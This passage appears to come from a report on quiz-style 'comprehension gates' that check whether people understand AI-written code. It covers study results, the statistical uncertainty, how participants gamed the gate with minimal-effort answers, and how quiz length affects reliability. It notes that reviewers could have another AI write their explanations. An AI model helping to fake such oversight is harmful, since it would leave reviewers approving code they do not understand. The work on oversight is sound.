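| Average time to build | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the program | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

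The gate took about 16 minutes and cut the failure rate in the repair task from 77 to 39 percent. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The gate included a question about how participants' code handled "state updates", which is where the fault was, so the benefit might be smaller for a fault elsewhere. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may itself have helped. The participants were also novices explaining code they had requested, whereas an overseer would usually be an expert reviewing someone else's.

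People may also try to get past a gate with as little effort as possible. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average, and 62 percent of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. At first, 72 percent of participants called the gate annoying or an obstacle. Reviewers at work could have another AI write the explanation.

Quiz length also matters. A reviewer who could answer 70 percent of all reasonable questions about a program has a 34 percent chance of getting three out of three right, but only a 3 percent chance of ten out of ten. Longer quizzes take more time to answer, but writing them need not be the main burden if a language model adapts the questions, as one did for Balepur and colleagues.

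Someone other than the AI that wrote the code should choose the questions, because an author that has overlooked a flaw is unlikely to ask about it. For research code, the quiz has to cover the changed lines and also where the data came from, which settings produced the reported result, and what result the reviewer would expect if the method did not work.
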